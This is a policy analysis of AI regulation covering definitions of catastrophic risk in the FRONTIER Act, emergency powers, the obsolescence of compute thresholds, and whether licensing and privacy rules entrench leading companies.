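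Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off between the risk of misuse and the risk that one organisation seizes power. Suppose each organisation that holds a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance each year of letting it reach someone who causes a disaster. The yearly chance of a disaster is then about 3 percent with three holders, almost 10 percent with ten, and 63 percent with a hundred. Suppose also that one holder tries to seize power, and that each of the others has a 50 percent chance of being able and willing to stop it. The chance that nobody stops the attempt is then 25 percent with three holders and 0.2 percent with ten.

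On these numbers, moving from three holders to ten is probably worthwhile, and moving from ten to a hundred is reckless. So the two theories do not always imply opposite policies, at least for modest changes. But the calculation depends on the holders acting independently. If one government can give orders to all ten companies, the other nine provide much less protection against that government, while the tenfold chance of a leak remains.

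Obedience raises a similar difficulty. Someone worried about loss of control wants a model to accept correction and shutdown from the people in charge. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want it to refuse if those people ask for help with a coup. A model could accept shutdown and still refuse to help with a coup, but its developers would have to train it to tell illegal orders from merely unusual ones.

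Secrecy raises the same problem. The House bill exempts independent auditors' reports on the largest developers from freedom-of-information requests. That makes it harder for attackers to learn about a model's weaknesses, but also for journalists to find out how far ahead one company is. Researchers even disagree about whether the spread of AI through ordinary life reduces risk or adds to it. Narayanan and Kapoor see wide availability as a source of resilience, because defenders get the tools too, whereas Kulveit and colleagues see dependence on AI as the way people lose their influence.

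### The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 together with Lori Trahan, Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other sponsors from the two parties. Under their text, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

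- helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The sponsors excluded information available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

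The clause on weapons reflects the theory of misuse, and the clauses on unsupervised conduct and evading control reflect the theory of loss of control. The definition almost entirely omits concentration of power. Suppose a president's staff use obedient AI systems to monitor opponents, draft orders and do the work of officials who have resigned in protest. Even without the exclusion for lawful federal activity, this case would fall outside the definition if nobody died, no property was damaged, people supervised the models closely, and the models neither helped with a weapon nor evaded control. The exclusion matters more in violent cases, where the result can depend on what counts as lawful, and a government consolidating its power has some influence over that. A coup could still meet the definition if, for instance, the plotters unlawfully used a new cyber weapon and did a billion dollars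 of damage, but it would count as misuse.

Gradual disempowerment does not meet the bill's definition of a catastrophe because it involves no single incident. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process without a "single defining event", in which many systems together weaken society until it cannot withstand a shock. If AI displaced ten million workers over ten years, there might not be a catastrophe, as the bill defines it, in any of those years. A stock market crash would not count as property damage, because the sponsors excluded the value of equity from their definition of property. Most of the harms that interest Narayanan and Kapoor, such as biased decisions and accidents with ordinary products, would be too small to count.

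Licensed auditors would judge whether the very largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. They would count all of the benefits but only the harms that meet the definition of catastrophic risk. A model that earned its users $100 billion and cost other people $150 billion in lost wages could easily pass, as long as it was unlikely to cause one of the listed disasters.

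Most of this came from the states. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the bill's June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's law, and that New York's and Illinois's provisions are substantially identical. California's definition of catastrophic risk has the same casualty and damage figures, the same single-incident requirement and the same exclusion for lawful federal activity. The federal sponsors added cyber weapons to the list of weapons, which is understandable, since Bullock reports that Trahan came to support the bill because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

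Officials could change many details later. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the rules for companies' safety frameworks every year and could raise the thresholds that determine which companies the law covers. But the Under Secretary could not lower those thresholds. The bill's section on rulemaking also provides no way to add another kind of harm, so Congress would have to do that.

Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. In December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared the revision with two newer proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They report that it leaves stronger state laws in force and sets no binding federal safety standards, and that Obernolte is not formally on the bill. They mention no change to the definition of catastrophic risk.

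The rival proposals go further but mostly address the same risks. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, these are stronger tools against misuse and loss of control. The proposals do little about a government that misuses AI itself, and licensing might give such a government more influence over the companies. All three proposals must start again if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, so their definitions are still easy to change, whereas California's has been in force for almost a year.

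### Emergency powers

For years, AI governance researchers gave emergency powers a central place, with a misaligned superintelligence or terrorists with an engineered virus in mind. Such scenarios, Winter and Bullock write, "require quick and decisive executive action above all else". Winter and Bullock want governments to build up their capacity to regulate AI, but they deliberately left out any radical expansion of laws like the Defense Production Act, which lets the US president direct private industry for national defence. They had concluded from the literature on concentration of power that governments could use the same authority against their opponents.

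Winter and Bullock's example is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which the government threatened to exclude the company from defence supply chains and to force it to change its model. Writing in April 2026, they thought the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Courts have since disagreed about whether the exclusion was legal. Winter and Bullock also admit that a government might need to take these same steps in a real emergency. Instead of broader emergency powers, they suggest prohibiting officials from using AI systems that cannot reliably refuse illegal orders, and investing in measures such as safety testing that help a government protect people without giving it much more power to threaten them.

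Two months later, on 12 June 2026, the government found an emergency power anyway. It used export controls to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock does not say whether the danger justified this, but objects that officials improvised with laws not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. The episode weakens the case for leaving emergency powers out, because an executive that feels it must act will look for another law that allows it to, and that law may have fewer safeguards.

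The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to write a limited power. Under the July text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent" catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. The company could ask for a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office explains that no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

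These limits are better than the ones Anthropic had in June, but they have gaps. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had followed, except on constitutional grounds, and the number of renewals is not capped. The rule binding the president applies only to action taken wholly or substantially because of imminent catastrophic risk. It might well have prevented the June order if the government feared cyberattacks on the scale in the definition. A president who gave a different reason, such as a contract dispute, would be largely free of it.

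Other politicians want quicker or broader powers. After the Hugging Face incident, members of both parties introduced a bill in July to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm", as Law360 reported. This will alarm anyone who thinks the main danger is concentration of power, while those who think it is loss of control may find 45 days of provisional authority too short.

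### Why a narrow regime may still be better

A legislator who tried to include everything a definition leaves out could produce a law that does nothing well. A regulator working from one or two theories of risk knows which specialists to hire and which tests to run. Companies can tell what the law requires, and a judge can decide whether officials exceeded it. A regulator working from all five would have to both restrict and widen access, demand both obedience and refusal, and decide each time which took priority. Companies could argue against every decision, because nearly any restriction makes some other risk worse.

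Broad definitions also give officials more discretion. Senator Warner's office (2026) published bill text in July that covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks posing "a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety". That wording covers nearly every theory in the table. It also covers nearly every capable model, since a good programming model can help with malware and a good financial model could disturb markets. Such wording is fairly harmless in a law about reports, but if it triggered a shutdown power, an administration could use it against almost any AI company it disliked.

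People worried about concentration of power have a reason to keep their own theory out of the FRONTIER Act's definition. Adding it would let the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can fire, halt a company's work because the company was becoming too powerful, and a would-be autocrat would find that authority useful. Addressing this risk probably requires other institutions, such as courts and inspectors who do not answer to the president.

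But a narrow mandate does not ensure that anyone can carry it out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the June draft authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the government's AI testing centre, and authority to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The July bill gave most of the work to the new Under Secretary and dropped both. An office without specialists could do little about even the dangers in its definition.

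### Keeping other dangers in view

The case for narrowness is strongest for powers to stop or punish, and much weaker for collecting information. Officials may do real damage if they ban a model over an unlikely danger, but they waste only a little time by asking about it.

Winter and Bullock distinguish rules that make companies publish information from rules that make them report it to an agency. Publication lets outside researchers look for dangers that officials have not thought of, and confidential reports can contain more detail. Neither has to be a large burden. They estimate that a reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden would have amounted to about five companies each sending one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea.

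Officials choose their questions according to their theory of AI risk. An agency that asks only about weapons tests will not learn which government offices use the most capable models, or who in a company can secretly change a model's instructions. Kulveit and colleagues want data on human influence, which no safety test of a single model would provide. Whistleblower protections can also depend on how a law defines risk. California's frontier law protects only employees responsible for dealing with catastrophic risks, so an engineer in another role who found a hidden loyalty in a model might have no protection under it. Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover anyone reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law.

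Governments could also keep several regimes side by side, each based on its own theory. A safety office might handle weapons, while competition authorities watched the largest companies and labour departments tracked the effects on jobs. If one regime's theory turned out to be wrong, the others would still be working. The drawbacks are duplicated paperwork and contradictory orders, with nobody in charge of settling the conflicts. The existing regimes would also add little variety. The three American state laws share much the same theory, though the EU's code of practice is somewhat broader.

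Preemption could still keep states from trying something different. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from setting their own requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, though it preserved child-protection laws and rules on how people use AI. The December proposals all allow stronger state laws.

Legislators can also widen a mandate as they learn more. In an early trial of this approach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, responded to the Hugging Face incident by seeking new provisions on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in August in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. But the incident reinforced a theory of risk that was already in the bill. Hacks and attacks make headlines and happen on a known date, while a slow loss of influence may never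 give a legislator a reason to propose an amendment in any particular week. If lawmakers widen a mandate only after incidents, it will probably keep growing toward misuse and loss of control.

Letting an agency add dangers to its remit by itself would be faster, but it would also let the executive enlarge its own powers, and the Supreme Court has recently limited how much authority Congress can hand to agencies. A legislature could instead let the agency question companies about a new danger as soon as it had published its reasons, but require a vote before it could halt a model because of that danger. Officials could then start collecting evidence on hidden loyalties or lost jobs without waiting for a disaster.

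## How quickly do the definitions in AI laws go out of date?

Officials have to establish that a law covers a company before they can question the company about any danger. Most frontier AI laws determine coverage mainly by a compute threshold, so a developer whose models stay below it usually has no obligations, whatever those models can do. The threshold goes out of date faster than almost anything else in these laws because the computation needed for a given ability changes every year.

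### What a compute threshold measures

Training a language model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The model predicts a piece of text, and the computer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the next prediction slightly better. This arithmetic is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Policy documents often confuse FLOP with FLOPS. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains, FLOP measures the amount of work, while FLOPS measures the speed of the hardware.

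A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of one. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the American one of 10^26.

Lawmakers had decent reasons for choosing training compute as the measure. Bommasani and colleagues point out that there are already fairly authoritative ways to calculate it, that developers can estimate it before they build the model, and that data centre operators might be able to check it. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a high threshold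 exempts everyone else.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators have so far relied on figures that companies report themselves, and none of the jurisdictions it compares has an independent way to verify them.

### Training keeps getting cheaper

Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations can do something dangerous, and the computation needed to match it falls by two-thirds each year as developers find better algorithms and data. After three years, matching it takes 10^26 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model with less than half the computation that triggers the EU's extra duties, and one twenty-seventh of the amount that triggers California's.

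Threefold is on the low side of current estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly reduction in computation at severalfold, possibly tenfold or more. The most useful figure probably comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into a single scale of ability and estimates how much less computation newer models need to reach the same score. Its central estimate is sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Among the models that used computation most efficiently for their time, the estimate is ninefold.

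MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an estimate at the high end, based only on the model that reached each level of ability with the least computation. One commenter on the LessWrong version considers sixtyfold too high and threefold too low. The commenter notes that estimates based on pretraining alone are biased downwards because they miss gains from later training and from distillation.

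| Yearly fall in computation | Where the rate comes from | Needed after three years to match 10^26 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
| 3-fold | The example above | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2 years 1 month |
| 6-fold | Central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
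| 9-fold | The same paper, most efficient models | 1.4 × 10^23 | 13 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The bottom row is hard to believe because it implies that in three years a developer could match one of today's large models with less computation than OpenAI probably used for GPT-2 in 2019. A rate measured over a year or two may not last for three. But even the slowest rate in the table is a problem for legislators, since its three years and four months is about as long as the EU took to turn its first draft of the AI Act into law.

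Congress adjusts tax brackets for inflation by formula, but lowering a compute threshold the same way, by dividing it by six every year, looks unwise given the history of gains in algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured improvement came from two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. The switch to the transformer alone accounts for 72 percent of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of computation. The gains were also far larger for big training runs than for small ones. If progress comes in a few jumps, a formula will set the threshold too low for years and then, after the next breakthrough, too high.

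### Whether a threshold should rise or fall

Developers are using far more computation to train their best models, even as a given ability takes less computation to achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year and have probably passed 10^26 operations. Three more years at that rate would make them 125 times larger. A model trained with 10^26 operations, once the largest ever built, would then have used less than 1 percent of the computation that the largest models use.

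A fixed threshold can therefore become too low for one purpose and too high for another at the same time. Legislators who want to cover only the most capable models need to raise it as the leading models improve, or it will also cover many ordinary products. But they need to lower it as the ability to help someone make a pathogen takes fewer resources to develop, if they want to cover every model that has it. American frontier laws do not clearly choose between these aims. The word "frontier" suggests a comparison with other models, but the laws define catastrophic risk by fixed amounts of death and damage.

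The case for definitions that track the leading models is stronger for some dangers than for others. A model that finds software flaws does less harm once defenders have used a better model to fix them, so last year's hacking ability may be less worrying this year. Vaccines and air filters improve much more slowly, so an ability to design pathogens would stay dangerous long after newer models had surpassed it.

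### Ability that training compute leaves out

A developer can also improve a model after training by letting it reason at length before it answers. Each token of that reasoning takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a thousand tokens and a hundred times as many to write a hundred thousand. The longer attempt will often solve problems that the shorter one can't, but none of this computation counts towards the threshold. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold regime bases its obligations only on training compute.

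*Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how developers could reach frontier abilities while staying below a threshold. Besides running a model for longer, developers could fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, or expand a trained one. Legislators can close some of these gaps by counting more kinds of training. The FRONTIER Act, for example, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has become more important relative to pretraining, which early rules were written for.

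Distillation is harder to deal with, because a small model trained on a large one's outputs acquires some of its ability without repeating its training. A regulator could add the large model's training compute to the small one's total, but then a student who fine-tuned a small model on a chatbot's answers might count as a frontier developer. Agent systems raise a similar problem. A company can give a model tools, memory and hundreds of copies of itself to work with, and the group may do things that a single copy cannot. None of this changes the model's training compute, so a legal definition based on the model alone does not cover the danger that comes from the system around it.

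### The EU's draft of 2021

A definition can also fail because legislators chose the wrong thing to define. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so software for screening job applicants would be high-risk and a spam filter would not. This was sensible for the products of the time, and it meant the Commission didn't have to predict which techniques would succeed.

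OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, while negotiations were still going on. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. The same model can screen job applicants, write poems or explain chemistry, and its developer may not know how a customer will use it. In 2023 the EU "scrambled to modify" the Act, in CSIS's words, and negotiators added separate duties for general-purpose models. In December 2023 they agreed to presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

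The United States had less luck with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Winter and Bullock describe as mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Congress wanted to control digital copying of music, so it regulated machines whose primary purpose was making such copies. People soon copied music with personal computers, which fell outside the definition because they have many other purposes, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that an early MP3 player did too. Congress had already passed its law when the technology changed, whereas the EU was still negotiating.

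The EU's rules are also more flexible than the American states' laws. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations can try to show that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold that does. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold.

### SB 1047 and DeepSeek

California's SB 1047 would generally have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The cost test reassured start-ups that they would stay outside the law even when computation became cheap. But because chips improve, $100 million buys more operations every year, so a fixed cost test exempts larger and larger training runs even if no one decides to loosen it.

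Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which did about as well as leading American models on many tests. DeepSeek reported that training it had cost $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

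DeepSeek said openly that the $5.6 million covers only V3's final training. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, salaries, and chip purchases, so nobody could have built V3 from nothing for that amount. It also excludes the later work that turned V3 into R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. And if DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as OpenAI alleged, part of V3's ability came from computation that someone else had paid for.

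These omissions matter a great deal for claims that advanced AI had become cheap, but much less for SB 1047, whose cost test also covered only the computation used in training. V3's training computation cost about 6 percent of the bill's threshold. V3 also fell below the compute thresholds. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. V3 shows that legislators could no longer assume that every model near the frontier would be expensive to train. It is not evidence that SB 1047 would have let a disaster through, because it caused no catastrophe.

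### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's legislature kept the 10^26 threshold in SB 53, the frontier AI law it passed in 2025, but replaced the cost test with a revenue test. Any company that trains a model above the threshold must make some basic disclosures, and one with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. From 2027, a state department will recommend updates to these definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

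The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. To be covered, a model had to meet thresholds of both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. Distilled models had a separate cost threshold of $5 million, just under DeepSeek's figure. The final law dropped both cost tests, and its definitions are much like California's.

V3 would fall outside both laws. Legislators had seen a cheap model come close to the frontier, but they still chose a compute threshold fourteen months older than that model. They may have had good reasons. A lower threshold would have covered more companies and met more opposition, and developers could more easily follow two laws that matched. But the new revenue test doesn't extend coverage to cheap models, because a company has to pass the compute threshold before its revenue matters.

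### The FRONTIER Act's one-way power

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act expected its thresholds to go out of date. Under the July 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the new Under Secretary of Commerce would review them at least every two years. The official would have to aim for the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", training costs and inflation. But the bill allows the official only to "increase" the thresholds.

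These instructions do not fit together well. If a threshold is meant to catch models with a particular dangerous ability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but the Under Secretary could take them into account only by deciding not to raise it. Suppose Congress passed the bill in early 2027 and the computation needed for some dangerous ability then fell sixfold each year. By the first review deadline in early 2029, an ability that had taken 10^26 operations would take 2.8 × 10^24. The Under Secretary could publish a finding that many models the law did not cover were now dangerous, but would then have to wait for Congress to act.

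Letting officials raise a threshold but not lower it mainly benefits developers just above it. An increase might exempt them, and regulation could never bring them back under the law. Companies below the threshold also gain, including those that are good at training with little computation, because no official could extend the law to them. The largest companies gain little directly, since the law would still cover them after any plausible increase, and they might face less regulated competitors. One can also defend the rule as a limit on executive power, because an official who could lower the threshold at will could subject almost any software company to audits and emergency orders.

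Letting the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it works well if only the largest models remain dangerous, and fails if cheaper ones become dangerous too. It also makes mistakes hard to correct. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and a model just below it then helped someone build a weapon, nothing in the July text would let the official restore the old number. A careful official might therefore never raise it, and the companies the sponsors wanted to spare would remain covered.

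The threshold also determines where the emergency powers apply. The summary from Representative Trahan's office describes orders that restrict a frontier model, so the Secretary of Commerce could not use them to stop a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations. The rule against using other federal powers instead also covers only frontier models, so a president could still improvise with export controls to stop a smaller model, without the time limits and hearings that Congress had written for larger ones.

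The November revision may have changed some of this. Hashim and colleagues do not mention the thresholds in their December comparison, so it is unclear whether the one-way power survives. But the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in force, so if the federal threshold turned out to be too high, a state could cover the models it missed.

### Other ways to decide who is covered

Regulators could instead test what models can do. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors propose this in part, with government evaluators testing models before a company uses them, even internally. A good test measures danger much more directly than the amount of computation does. But somebody has to decide which of the many thousands of models to test, and a model may have dangerous abilities that no one thought to look for. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects such tests as the main trigger,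 but recommends using them to adjust the compute threshold over time.

Tests also go out of date, and the FRONTIER Act is stricter about old tests than about an old threshold. Under the bill, each independent organisation that assesses the largest developers would have to explain how its methods will keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if new technology made those methods obsolete.

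Legislators could instead set thresholds based on the developer's finances. The FRONTIER Act has a "large" tier for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Its "very large" tier raises those thresholds to $5 billion and $10 billion, and *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that it covers roughly five companies. A threshold for development spending is harder to evade than one for computing operations, because it counts fine-tuning and experiments as well as the final training run. But development spending has little to do with how dangerous any one model is, and Bommasani and colleagues think that general thresholds based on the developer are undesirable at present.

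Combining the tests also leaves gaps. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the bill's lowest tier, which has no revenue requirement, because the June draft would have let a well-funded lab with no sales train frontier models without any obligations. The new tier is an improvement, but such a lab would still be exempt from the safety framework and the annual audit, even if it spent $10 billion, because those requirements start at $50 million in revenue. A company that spent that much without training a model above 10^26 operations would not be covered at all.

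A third possibility is to let an agency write the definition, as the European Commission partly can. This is the quickest way to correct a mistake, but it also gives companies a reason to lobby the agency continually, and they may hesitate to invest if the definition could change next year. How much discretion is acceptable depends on what the definition triggers. Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the threshold for incident reports, where an error would mean some extra paperwork for a company, and reserve for itself any change that would expose more companies to emergency orders.

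A simple compute threshold has faults, but it is hard to replace as a way to decide which developers to look at first. A start-up can easily tell that 10^26 operations are far beyond its budget, without hiring a lawyer to assess whether its product is dangerous. A developer planning a larger run knows before it starts that the law will apply, whereas a capability test can't be run until the model exists, and by then the model could be stolen. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute, if governments use it at all, probably works best as an inexpensive initial filter for companies that may need closer scrutiny, and *Beyond Training* takes much the same view. An outdated filter does limited damage if officials can also examine models that fall below it, as the Commission can. The American laws cover only developers that cross the threshold, so if the number is wrong, they cover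 too many developers or too few.

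## Do licensing regimes protect the leading AI companies?

The largest AI companies may object less to a law than companies just above its threshold do, because they can afford the lawyers and testers needed to comply, and rivals that can't may never reach the market. Critics make this argument most often against licensing, which requires a company to get official permission before releasing a product. No American statute requires a licence for an AI model, but since June 2026 the federal government has acted somewhat as if one did.

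### How rules can favour incumbents

The simplest way a licensing regime can protect the leading AI companies is through compliance costs that take a larger share of revenue from smaller competitors. Suppose that complying with an AI law requires staff who cost $5 million a year, whatever the size of the company. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.025 percent of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 1 percent and one with $50 million would spend 10 percent.

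A licence is a higher barrier, because an official can refuse it even to a company that has the money. In a 1971 article, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often get regulation because they want it. A few firms each gain a great deal from a rule that keeps competitors out, while millions of customers each lose a little, so the firms lobby and the customers don't. Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Congress opened the market in 1978, over the objections of most large airlines.

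Companies also gain influence from what they know. Most people who understand frontier models well work for the companies that build them, so a regulator has to consult those companies or hire their staff. It may also copy their procedures. CSIS found that American state laws already resemble what the leading developers were doing voluntarily. Copying is often sensible, since the companies have at least tried the procedures, but it forces newcomers that work differently to change their methods when the leaders don't have to.

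Licensing can protect the leading companies even if no official is corrupt. A company's support for regulation does not show that it wants protection, because a company that sincerely thought its industry was dangerous would also ask for rules that bind everyone.

### First movers in politics

Stigler was mostly writing about mature industries. In *Regulating AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, the Stanford political economist Callander (2025) examines industries that are still growing. In his account, policymakers mostly learn what a technology does by watching people use it, but wider use also makes the industry richer and better able to block regulation. By the time policymakers know which rule is right, they may be too weak to impose it. This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma in which regulation becomes harder because an interest group has grown.

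In Callander's account, an industry's political power depends on how many voters work in it or supply it, how much the public likes it, how much money it has, and where its voters live, so it does not simply match the industry's size. The cryptocurrency industry employed few people but became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. AI companies are similar in that they have plenty of money and the public is uneasy about them.

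He then argues that the first companies in a market are also the first to gain political influence, which can lock in their technology. If a newcomer is about to overtake them with a different technical approach, they can lobby for standards that suit their own. Newcomers who expect this will imitate the leaders from the start, so nobody explores the alternatives. Suppose a start-up builds a system that keeps learning after release. A law that requires tests of each finished model would suit the established developers, but the start-up would have to ask for an exemption, much as the designers of molten-salt reactors did.

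The chapter is a short theoretical argument with no data on AI, and AI companies have a simpler reason to resemble one another, since large language models work. Its proposed remedies are also in tension with Stigler's argument. Callander suggests creating a new agency devoted to AI before the industry is strong, so that companies cannot shop among existing agencies for a friendly one. But the Civil Aeronautics Board also dealt with one industry. He acknowledges the danger of capture and thinks a new agency reduces it, but his only example is consumer finance, where Congress created a dedicated bureau after the misconduct of the 2000s.

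His other remedy is to keep the industry divided, for instance by separating the businesses that have the money from those that have the jobs and the public's sympathy. Companies that disagree will lobby against one another and reveal what they know. AI companies already do some of this on their own. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans for federal regulation eight days apart.

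### What happened after the GDPR

The best measurements of whether regulation protects leading companies come from privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and restricted what companies could do with personal data, with fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue. It requires no licence, so these measurements show only the effects of compliance costs and legal risk.

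Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and similar services. They scanned more than 27,000 popular sites throughout 2018, appearing as a visitor from France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the average site used about 15 percent fewer suppliers.

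Sites mostly dropped the small suppliers. The study measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares, which is higher when a few companies hold most of the market. The index rose 17 percent across all suppliers, from 146 to 171, and 25 percent in advertising. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9 percent kept Google's. Without Google and Facebook, concentration would have fallen slightly.

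By the end of 2018, overall concentration had fallen back to where it started, although advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues warn against reading much into the later figures, because the industry was changing anyway and the law covered so many sites that they had no clean control group. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry over its practices until December 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old suppliers because they had stopped worrying about enforcement. An index of 171 is also very low. American regulators at the time called a market highly concentrated above 2,500, a level that several narrower categories, such as visitor statistics, had passed long before the GDPR.

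The effect on new products looks larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new ones entering each quarter fell by 47 percent. Few people had used the apps that disappeared. The drop in new apps probably matters more, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. The law discouraged some good ideas as well as bad ones, since the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

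In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app but decided not to launch it. Janßen and colleagues had few apps outside the law's reach for comparison, which makes other causes harder to rule out. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, so a change in Google's own policies probably doesn't explain the drop. But that comparison covers only new apps, and Google may have removed some old ones for other reasons.

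### How far the evidence applies to AI

The GDPR covers two-person start-ups as well as Google, while California's frontier law exempts almost everyone. The evidence on the GDPR is therefore more relevant to rules such as the EU's high-risk requirements than to frontier laws. The EU requirements will apply to many ordinary companies that sell hiring or credit software, and may well lead to fewer new products in those markets. A developer that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can also pay for a safety framework, so the cost of compliance is unlikely to stop it.

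The behaviour of the websites may carry over better to AI. They seem to have preferred Google, without being told to, because they considered a large supplier a better product or a safer legal choice. A bank buying an AI model might reason the same way, especially if the government had tested one company's model and not another's. An exemption for small developers wouldn't help with this, because the harm comes from the customer's caution, and the exemption might even make the product look riskier.

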